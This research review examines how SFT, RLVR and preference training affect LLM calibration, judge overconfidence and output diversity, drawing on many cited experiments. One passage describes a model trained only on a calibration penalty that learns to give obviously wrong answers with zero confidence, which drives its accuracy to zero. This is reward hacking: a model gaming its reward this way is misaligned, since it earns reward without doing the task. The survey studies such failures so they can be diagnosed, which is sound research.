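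Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would produce the opposite result, because a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it would only have given an answer that it had good reason to believe. On the four-option MMLU questions, however, the researchers supplied every answer, including the three wrong ones, so an answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise the model's confidence even though the model had not chosen it.

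Ownership bias therefore differs from judges' preference for their own writing, which depends on the text itself. It may also start before RL. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that SFT alone lowered OLMo-3's entropy on its own text in the assistant's turn, though they didn't measure confidence in correctness.

A developer can reduce this bias without retraining the model. After the model answers a question, the developer can start a new conversation, put the answer in the user's message and ask how likely it is to be correct. For P(True), tuned models in the chat format had an average ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.10 for the base models. Asking this way lowers the tuned models' average ECE by about 0.10, which closes roughly half of the gap.

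Some of this improvement may come from lower confidence overall. Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. With P(True), the total was about 198% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135% when they appeared as the user's. Any change that lowered every score would also have reduced ECE. The researchers did find many wrong answers that got up to 60% confidence when presented as the model's own and almost none when presented as the user's, so reframing can help with the errors that matter most. But they didn't report AUROC, which would show whether reframing makes correct answers easier to tell from wrong ones.

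### Confidence when judging others

A model judging another model's work usually reads the solution in the user's message, so it already has the benefit of reframing. We should therefore expect it to be less overconfident than a model assessing its own answer in the same conversation. It would probably still be more overconfident than a base model, because reframing closes only part of the gap.

Even without preference training, models can judge other models' answers more easily than their own. Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, and that models of every size were better at sorting a smaller model's answers into correct and incorrect than at sorting their own. A model's own answers are often hard for it to judge because it is unlikely to produce an answer it would rate as obviously wrong.

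Ownership bias could return if a developer asks how sure a judge is after the judge has given its verdict on a solution. Someone else wrote the solution, but the verdict is in the assistant's turn, so the judge may be too confident in it. Asking for the probability that the solution is correct before the judge gives a verdict, or asking about the verdict in a new conversation, should reduce this risk. None of these studies tested either approach on judges.

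*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), summarising earlier research, lists step-by-step reasoning alongside RL as a threat to the calibration that models have after pre-training. Once a judge has written an argument that a solution is correct, it is almost certain to write "correct" next, however weak the argument. Suppose a judge checks the same solution many times, and 70% of the checks give a 99% probability that it is correct, while the rest give 1%. The average is about 70%, but every single check looks nearly certain. Averaging over several written checks, as Zhang and colleagues did with their verifiers, can therefore reveal uncertainty that a single check hides, unless RL has made every check reach the same conclusion.

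These experiments also used mostly short answers, such as a letter, a fact or the result of a word problem. A judge may have to assess a proof or a program several pages long, in which one bad step makes it all wrong. A judge that is well calibrated on short answers could still be far too confident about a long solution because it missed the bad step. To find out whether preference training makes this worse, researchers would need to test the base, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints of one model on the same long solutions by other models.

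## Does training on checkable answers make a model overconfident?

Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are usually overconfident, but most of the models tested were already overconfident before this training. RLVR rarely fixes the problem and sometimes makes it a little worse. Some evidence suggests that RL improves calibration, but in much of it the model's confidence stayed about the same while its accuracy rose.

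### Multiple-choice questions and safety labels

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared SFT with RLVR on tasks where the final answer is a single token, such as "B" or "Unsafe", and used that token's probability as the model's confidence. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI Moderation, a set of messages labelled safe or unsafe. They tested the models on both datasets and on two that weren't used in training, OpenBookQA (science questions) and XSTest (more prompts to label safe or unsafe). The safety tasks are close to judging because the model gives a verdict on text that someone else wrote.

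SFT raised the probability of the correct label. RLVR used GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. The table shows the smallest model's results on CommonsenseQA, followed by averages over all twelve combinations of model size and test set. The last row shows results for a fix that Yaldiz and colleagues propose.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B on CommonsenseQA | ECE, 1.7B on CommonsenseQA | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
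|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with the repair | 73.7% | 0.160 | 86.3% | 0.085 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all twelve cases, but the models stayed about as confident as before. An overconfident model's average confidence can be estimated by adding its accuracy and its ECE. Across all twelve cases, GRPO raised this estimate from 98.3% to 99.3%. For the 1.7B model on CommonsenseQA, the estimate was 97% before GRPO and 98% after, so ECE fell only because accuracy rose. After SFT, the estimate for that model was 76%.

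So GRPO left existing overconfidence in place and perhaps added slightly to it. The starting models, which Yaldiz and colleagues call "base" models, are Qwen3's finished chat models, and earlier training had already made them almost certain of everything. The researchers argue that RLVR would make a calibrated model overconfident too, because it keeps raising the probability of any answer that earns a reward. Their argument fits the optimum for a 0/1 reward, but they didn't test it.

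Another weakness of the comparison with SFT is that the GRPO models reasoned in writing before answering, while the SFT models answered immediately because the datasets contained no reasoning to imitate. The gap in calibration could therefore come from the reasoning rather than from RL. To separate the two, researchers would need to train one model with GRPO to answer immediately and another with SFT to reason first. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint from each run by its score on the test set, which inflates the results for both methods.

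### Why the final token is almost always certain

Yaldiz and colleagues' own diagnosis suggests that reasoning has a large effect on confidence. They sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting models. The models gave the final token a probability above 0.99 in 95–100% of samples, depending on the model and dataset, whether or not the answer was right.

They conclude that GRPO couldn't improve calibration because it had no calibrated samples to reinforce. But more varied samples would have helped only if the reward also depended on confidence, and here a right answer given with a probability of 0.6 gets the same reward as one given with 0.99.

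A second experiment tested where the certainty comes from. After a model had reasoned to one label, the researchers replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question in the same dataset that led to a different label. The model switched to the new label 92–100% of the time and again gave it a probability close to 1. The final token therefore copies the reasoning's conclusion, even when the reasoning is about the wrong question. Its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a label, not how likely that label is to be right.

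The same probably applies to a judge that writes out a check before its verdict, whether or not it was trained with RL, which is another reason to average over several checks.

### Training the final token separately

The repair trains the reasoning with GRPO but gives the final token its own loss. The target for that token is a probability of 100% for the chosen option if the answer is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. Yaldiz and colleagues used equal probabilities for wrong answers, rather than the correct label, so that the final token would not contradict the reasoning before it.

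This choice means that even perfect training would leave the model somewhat overconfident. Suppose the reasoning is right a fraction p of the time and there are K options. The loss is then lowest when the chosen option has a probability of

p + (1 − p)/K

For p = 0.7, that is 0.76 with five options and 0.85 with two. The bias is therefore largest for yes-or-no verdicts, the kind a verifier gives.

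The repair lowered GRPO's ECE in all twelve cases with little change in average accuracy. On the moderation data, however, Yaldiz and colleagues got lower ECE with a simple rescaling method, isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to fit a rising step curve from confidence to observed accuracy. It cut the ECE of the ordinary GRPO models from 0.11–0.12 to 0.04–0.05, while the repair alone reached 0.07–0.09.

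Neither result shows that the scores became useful. When nearly every score is close to 1, rescaling can achieve a low ECE by giving every verdict a probability equal to the average accuracy. AUROC would show whether right verdicts still got higher scores than wrong ones, but Yaldiz and colleagues don't report it.

### A comparison without written reasoning

Xie and colleagues avoided comparing models that reason with models that don't. In their experiment on Qwen3-4B, they measured confidence on four classification tasks as the probability of the chosen label, and on the other three tasks as the probability of "Yes" when the model assessed its own answer. Every version of the model gave the label without reasoning first, and the "Yes" or "No" without a written check. Even with all versions answering in the same way, SFT gave much better calibration, cutting average ECE to 0.034 while GRPO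 left it at 0.135.

Their detailed results also show how a 0/1 reward changes verdicts. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, they sorted the model's answers by the probability of "Yes" and divided them into ten equal groups. These are the five groups from the third lowest to the seventh. Each cell gives the share of answers that were correct, then the average probability of "Yes":

| Group | Before training | After GRPO | After SFT |
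|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 24% correct, 23% "Yes" | 17% correct, 0% "Yes" | 15% correct, 23% "Yes" |
| 4th | 34% correct, 98% "Yes" | 30% correct, 0% "Yes" | 23% correct, 31% "Yes" |
| 5th | 45% correct, 100% "Yes" | 44% correct, 1% "Yes" | 44% correct, 46% "Yes" |
| 6th | 59% correct, 100% "Yes" | 67% correct, 96% "Yes" | 64% correct, 64% "Yes" |
| 7th | 74% correct, 100% "Yes" | 79% correct, 100% "Yes" | 81% correct, 78% "Yes" |

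Before training, the model was almost certain that its answers in the fourth group were correct, although only 34% were. After GRPO, its verdict switched from "No" to "Yes" between the groups that were 44% and 67% correct. A 0/1 reward favours a switch at 50%. GRPO improved the model's verdicts on this test, and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869. But it left almost no intermediate scores, so the model was nearly certain that the answers in the fifth group were wrong, although 44% were correct.

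A judge can therefore be overconfident when it rejects answers as well as when it accepts them. If a developer sends uncertain cases to a person, the fifth group most needs that review, but after GRPO the model's scores would not identify it.

Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of SFT after RL to restore calibration. They didn't test that sequence directly, since their SFT, GRPO and DPO runs all started from the same chat model. They treat SFT as a repair because they believe that model's earlier training ended with GRPO. It's uncertain whether it did, because Alibaba trained the original Qwen3-4B to imitate larger models.

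SFT needn't reduce accuracy if it uses the model's own correct solutions. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, but it rose to 94.6% when they used correct solutions sampled from the model itself. Average accuracy across all seven tasks was 82.0% after SFT and 80.6% after GRPO.

### Reasoning models that state their confidence

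Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking Out Loud* that models trained by RL were better calibrated. They asked models to reason through a problem, answer it and state a confidence from 0% to 100%. They compared three models at each of two sizes: a Qwen2.5 chat model, a Qwen2.5 base model fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and a version of that fine-tuned model with further RL. The further RL was on coding for the 14-billion-parameter model and on maths for the 32-billion-parameter model.

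The table gives averages over four reasoning benchmarks, covering competition maths, science and logic puzzles. The last column averages two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA and FreshQA, counting only the questions each model tried to answer.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, reasoning | ECE, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B chat model | 28.6% | 0.571 | 0.598 | 0.531 |
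| 14B after SFT on R1's outputs | 50.0% | 0.309 | 0.746 | 0.621 |
| 14B after further RL | 54.5% | 0.262 | 0.769 | 0.610 |
| 32B chat model | 30.7% | 0.520 | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| 32B after SFT on R1's outputs | 62.4% | 0.240 | 0.762 | 0.593 |
| 32B after further RL | 62.5% | 0.182 | 0.815 | 0.533 |

RL lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on all four reasoning benchmarks at both model sizes. But at 14B, ECE fell by 4.7 points while accuracy rose by 4.5, so the model's stated confidence hardly changed. Yaldiz and colleagues found the same pattern with token probabilities.

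At 32B, confidence did fall on competition maths, where ECE improved from 0.240 to 0.183 even though accuracy dropped from 65.7% to 51.3%. Such a large drop in accuracy is strange for a model just trained with RL on maths, so this result needs checking. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and ECE fell by 5.8, so better accuracy again explains most of the improvement.

AUROC is better evidence that RL helped, because it doesn't rise automatically with accuracy. It increased in six of eight comparisons, though often only slightly. The much larger improvement came from SFT on R1's outputs, which shows that a model can learn to state useful confidence by imitation. R1 had itself been trained with RL, so that training may have contributed to the improvement.

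When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a second message after the answer, the 14B model with only SFT had a lower ECE than the RL version on all four reasoning benchmarks. This contradicts their claim that the RL models were the best calibrated on reasoning tasks at every size and with all three ways of asking for confidence. Of the three, asking in a second message is the closest to having a model judge its own answer.

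On factual questions, the SFT and RL versions of the 14B reasoning model were both worse calibrated than the chat model. At 32B, further RL brought expected calibration error back to about the chat model's level. The reasoning models also declined to answer far less often. The 14B chat model declined 1,136 questions, compared with 102 for the SFT version and 103 for the RL version. Most of this drop appeared after SFT, before the further RL. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the 14B RL model was right 2.75% of the time and stated an average confidence of about 70%.

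### Why the results disagree

The experiments measured different kinds of confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues used the probability of a token that copies the conclusion of the reasoning, while Zeng and colleagues used a number that the model writes after reasoning. That number can reflect signs of difficulty in the reasoning, such as a failed attempt or two conflicting results. Zeng and colleagues' models were less accurate and stated lower confidence when they reasoned for longer. Yaldiz and colleagues limited outputs to 256 tokens in GRPO training, which leaves little room for signs of difficulty.

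Ma and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence in one experiment, in which they trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO and tested it on five maths benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from the individual benchmark scores, because two of the published averages don't match those scores. Excess confidence measures how far confidence exceeds accuracy, counting only the confidence levels at which the model is overconfident.

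| Measure of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Excess confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Output probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The results of this one training run could support either side. ECE improved for both output probability and stated confidence. Excess confidence got worse for output probability but better for stated confidence. AUROC fell for both, and after GRPO, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers.

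The way confidence was measured therefore can't fully explain the different results, because stated confidence became less informative in Ma and colleagues' study but usually more informative in Zeng and colleagues' comparison. The models also differed. Zeng and colleagues' RL models started from versions that already wrote long reasoning and stated an average confidence of roughly 80–86%. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Its stated confidence was already poor at identifying errors before training, and rewarding correct answers provided no incentive to improve it.

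ECE also depends on the difficulty of the test. A model that always states 98% confidence has an ECE of 0.04 on a test where it scores 94%, and 0.48 on one where it scores 50%. Differences in ECE between tests, or before and after a large gain in accuracy, can therefore reflect accuracy more than the model's awareness of its errors.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

If calibration doesn't come from rewarding correct answers, developers can reward it directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* calls its method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

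R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96, while a wrong one with 80% confidence loses 0.64.

Adding a penalty for poor calibration could lead a model to give obviously wrong answers with zero confidence, because such answers are perfectly calibrated. A model trained on this penalty alone (the Brier term) learned to do this, and its accuracy fell to zero.

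With the correctness term included, the model earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to report is still p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule that lacks this property. Under it, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a higher average reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. In a toy task with highly uncertain outcomes, a model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer, while one trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. But on a realistic question-answering task, the logarithmic version worked almost as well as the Brier version.

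The main experiment trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often face real uncertainty. They used GRPO without dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a step that can itself cause overconfidence. They also trained a second copy of the base model, by supervised learning, to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The table compares these methods on HotpotQA and on six tasks that were not used in training:

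| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate verifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

This experiment is a better test of whether RLVR creates overconfidence, because it starts from a true base model and adds only RL. After RLVR, the model's stated confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer, while the base model's averaged at most 93%. On new tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

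But the researchers asked the two models for confidence in different ways. They prompted the base model to consider its confidence while solving the problem, but appended a request for a number to the RLVR model's answer. When they prompted the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on new tasks fell to 0.39, about the same as the base model's. So some or all of the apparent harm may come from the difference in prompts.

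The benefit of RLCR is much larger and doesn't depend on the written analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.34 for RLVR with the analysis. RLCR was also better calibrated than RLVR when the researchers started from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct (0.09 versus 0.38 on HotpotQA) and Qwen3-8B (0.23 versus 0.36).

When the researchers trained the models on maths, a separate verifier was better than RLCR at identifying wrong answers to maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Both had an ECE of 0.10. The verifier lost this advantage on new tasks, where its AUROC was 0.55 and RLCR's was 0.60.

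### How well does calibration transfer?

RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is far better than RLVR's, but it is still large and combines errors in opposite directions. The HotpotQA-trained model was too confident on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. It was much too cautious on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. RLVR's ECE there was only 0.09, because always claiming near-certainty gives a low ECE when 91% of answers are right. RLCR's confidence adjusted to a task's difficulty, but not enough. A developer would still need labelled examples from a new task before setting a confidence cut-off.

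*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports little or no loss of accuracy on the tasks used for training, but Ma and colleagues found a larger loss when they tried RLCR on Qwen3-8B. They argue that rewards for accuracy and calibration can conflict. If a model's more confident answers are also more often right, training it to give right answers raises its average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence.

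RLCR averaged 56.5% on the paper's five maths benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. But GRPO scored only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, so the like-for-like difference was about one point. The most striking drop, from 40.0% to 32.8%, was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, uses the correctness reward to train only the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward to train only the stated confidence. The confidence target combines the outcome of the current attempt with the model's success rate across all its attempts at the same problem. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.13, about the same as RLCR's.

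Other methods address the narrow range of confidence that models state. If a model almost always states 95%, RL has few lower-confidence responses to reinforce, even when they would earn more reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a round of SFT before RL to widen the range, and reports better calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains the model to state its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer separately.

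*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that after RLCR or DCPO, stated confidence still clusters on a few values, which right and wrong answers share. The paper replaces the written number with the relative probability of two reserved tokens, trained by regression to match whether the answer was right. Because those tokens have no other use, their probability doesn't have to match the conclusion of the reasoning, and it can vary smoothly, whereas a written number jumps from 90% to 95%.

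## Does a loss of output diversity carry over into judging?

A loss of output diversity may carry over into judging, but most of the evidence is indirect. RL can narrow the range of answers a model writes, although SFT sometimes narrows it more. Researchers have also found judges whose verdicts vary too little, but most of their experiments compare prompts or finished models and so can't show that RL was the cause.

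### Measuring diversity

Output diversity is how much a model's answers vary when it responds to the same prompt many times. In mode collapse, those answers concentrate on a few typical ones. Researchers can measure diversity by counting the distinct answers or calculating their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples that give each answer. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two answers has 1 bit. Longer texts rarely match exactly, so researchers usually convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far apart the embeddings are.

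A common measure for maths and programming is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 20% of the time. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@20 is about 99%. If RL raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@20 falls to 50%.

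Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly. A model that gives the same right answer every time gets a perfect score at every k, even though its outputs have no diversity.

### How much does RL narrow a model's outputs?

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made outputs less diverse than SFT did, both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts.

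The best-known evidence on RLVR comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). RLVR-trained models had higher pass@k than their base models at small k, but lower pass@k at large k. The paper concludes that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions its base model could already produce, but doesn't add new ones.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) found that these crossovers are much less certain than they appear from the published curves. Yang tested nine public RLVR models at commonly used limits on output length, including four that the 2025 paper had relied on. Only one showed a statistically significant crossover, and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing many models. Length limits also distort the comparison, because base models reach them more often. One base model hit an 8,000-token limit in 31% of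 its attempts, compared with 12% for its RLVR version. With a 32,000-token limit and new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters did show crossovers, but two with 7 billion did not.

Yang also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with either GRPO or SFT. Each model then attempted 1,000 problems 256 times:

| Model | Distinct answers per problem | Share of attempts giving the most common answer |
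|---|---|---|
| Base | 18.2 | 51% |
| SFT | 8.6 | 69% |
| GRPO (four runs) | 4.0–4.4 | 83–85% |

This is strong evidence that RL can narrow a model's answers, though some of the narrowing is just the removal of errors. On a further 3,000 problems, one of the GRPO runs raised pass@1 by 23 points, while SFT raised it by 12. After 4,096 attempts at each problem, the GRPO models had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, and the SFT model had solved 24 more. None of the GRPO losses was statistically significant at that point, but one run showed a significant crossover with fewer attempts.

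*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how GRPO can make a model lose solutions that the base model rarely finds. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including a correct one. Most groups therefore contain no success to reinforce, while training on other problems continues to change the model.

In another set of experiments, RL did much less of the narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, from maths to creative writing. The "Think" models first learned from reasoning written by two other models, and the "Instruct" models from a wider range of sources. A third group had RL and no other post-training. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, measured by the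 distance between embeddings:

| Models | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

RL may have removed little diversity from the Think and Instruct models because earlier training stages had already reduced it. The RL-only models had not been narrowed beforehand, but RL may not have changed them much. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. On GSM8K, the Instruct model's RL stage removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's.

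A finished model's lack of output diversity is therefore weak evidence about RL's effect on it, and so is its behavior as a judge.

### When repeated verdicts stop showing doubt

A developer can run a judge several times on the same solution and treat disagreement among the verdicts as a sign of uncertainty. This works only if the verdicts vary when the judge is likely to be wrong.

Suppose a judge answers "correct" with probability 0.7 for solutions that are correct 70% of the time. Ten independent verdicts on a solution will all be "correct" only about 3% of the time. As calculated earlier, RL with a 0/1 reward and a weak KL penalty can raise the judge's probability of answering "correct" from 0.7 to 0.992, which makes all ten verdicts "correct" 92% of the time. The solutions are still wrong 30% of the time, but repeated sampling now rarely produces an "incorrect" verdict that would indicate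 this.

Experiments on problem solving show that repeated answers can add less information when a model's outputs are less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-only model with a Think model whose written reasoning was switched off. Each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the RL-only model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, but by only 7 points for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's accuracy because the models tended to settle on the misconception.

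One of Yang's experiments is closer to judging. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models that showed crossovers, about 3% of the problems accounted for the whole loss at large k. The base model sometimes solved these problems, but the RLVR models never did in 128 attempts, and more than half of their attempts ended in the same wrong answer. Yang then gave one of the RLVR models the beginning of a correct solution to some of the problems it could no longer solve. Even when given the first 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, the model reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

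A judge reading a correct solution may drift back to its own wrong answer in the same way. If so, it will reject the solution, and running it again will usually produce the same verdict. But Yang had models continue solutions, not judge them, so the link from RL to repeated wrong verdicts is an inference from how these models solve problems.

### When scores collapse to one value

Many judges score answers on a scale, such as 1 to 9. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Developers usually keep only the most likely score, called the mode, and discard the rest of the distribution.

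Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both distributions have a mode of 7, but their averages are 7.8 and 5.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that different distributions can share a mode, and recommends using the average. If training raised the probability of a 7 to 99% in both cases, the averages would be 7.02 and 6.96. The better answer would still have the higher average, but a tiny error could reverse the order.

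Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether using the discarded probabilities makes judgments more accurate. They used GPT-4o and three smaller models to pick the better of two answers from RewardBench and MT-Bench, which supply human preferences. The average was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the advantage came from ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time without reasoning first, the mode tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 69% of those.

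Wang and colleagues also found that written reasoning narrows the distribution of a judge's scores. On a 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.103 when it scored immediately and 0.039 when it reasoned first. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing the reasoning raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with the average score, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the mode. Reasoning still helped some judges. When Llama chose directly between two answers, removing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 74.2% to 68.6%.

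This experiment changed the prompt, not the training, so it doesn't measure the effect of RL. RL-trained reasoning models usually write a long argument before giving a score, so they may have the same problem, but that is an inference. Wang and colleagues used only one piece of reasoning per judgment, and averaging over several could restore some of the spread.

Fully trained judges differ greatly in how much of a scale they use. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models score solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used much of the range, while scores from two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, clustered near 10. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with RL too, so RL doesn't always make a judge's scores cluster at the top.

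*JudgeSense* (2026) also found no total collapse among 25 judges. The lowest entropy on any task was 0.881 bits, about that of a judge that gives one verdict 70% of the time and the other 30%. On a five-point scale for coherence, every judge used at least four points. But these figures describe verdicts across different items. A judge that accepted half the items and rejected the other half would have 1 bit of entropy, even if it gave the same verdict every time it saw a particular item. The result therefore rules out judges that approve everything, but not judges that give the same verdict each time on an item they are uncertain about.

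When a judge's scores do collapse to a single value, they become useless for training. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a judge that gives every answer a 9 provides no reason to prefer one over another. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a version of this for models that write reasoning for an executor, the system that acts on it. The reward combines a judge's score for the reasoning with the executor's chance of success when using it. If the judge's score is constant, only the executor's chance of success affects the ranking.

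### When people disagree

For some questions, a judge should report how much people disagree. Suppose ten people rate whether a message is hateful, and six say yes. A judge sampled ten times answers "yes" all ten times. The human ratings have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while the judge's answers have zero. Because the judge agrees with the majority, it scores as fully accurate on a test based on majority votes. But it would give the same ten answers if all ten people had said yes, so its answers don't show how the people were split.

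Common measures of accuracy reward a judge for always giving the majority answer. If 60% of human raters say "yes", a judge that always says "yes" agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. A judge that says "yes" 60% of the time, matching the human split, is more informative but agrees with a random rater only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). To score the second judge higher, a test has to compare each judge's probability of saying "yes" with the human split. On that measure, the first judge is off by 0.4 and the second by 0.

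Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, used this measure on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. They asked models what share of people would choose a given label. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without written reasoning, with DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from it, which they call RLVR models. The table shows the average error on items where between a third and a half of the raters disagreed with the majority, calculated from the published results for five datasets:

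| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Chat model, written reasoning | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| R1 and its distilled models | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that RLVR-style reasoning makes models worse at predicting human disagreement. Their table supports this when the R1 models are compared with chat models that also reasoned. But without examples in the prompt, the R1 models did better than chat models that answered immediately. On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agreed, the R1 models came closer to the human split in 62% of comparisons.

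No group did well on the contested items. The share of people choosing a label on these items was between a third and two-thirds, so a model that always answered "50%" would have an average error of at most 0.17, lower than any figure in the table.

The role of RL is also uncertain. Only the largest of the five R1 models went through RL, and the other four were trained to imitate its outputs. The chat models had gone through RLHF, so the experiment compares two kinds of post-training, not models with and without RL. Ni and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference when they read 40 examples. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while DeepSeek's chat model considered how people's backgrounds might differ. They suggest that training on maths and code encourages models to look for a single answer.

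Asking a model for the human split works much better than sampling its verdicts. In 98% of comparisons on the contested items, the percentage the model stated was closer to the human split than the share of its ten sampled verdicts. This is partly because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so the samples missed the disagreement. But developers who take a majority vote over repeated verdicts ask for much the same thing.

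RL can also train a model to report human disagreement. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a method that converts the model's label and stated confidence into a probability for each label. The reward is higher when these probabilities are closer to the actual split in human labels.

### Equally good answers

People can also disagree about which of two good answers is better. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. They sampled 50 answers per request from each model, and in 79% of cases the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

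Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that this evidence is weaker than it looks. The original paper compared these similarities with those between answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally very low. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when answers responded to the same request with different ideas, 20–32% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But without human answers to the same requests, it's unclear whether models' answers are less diverse than people's.

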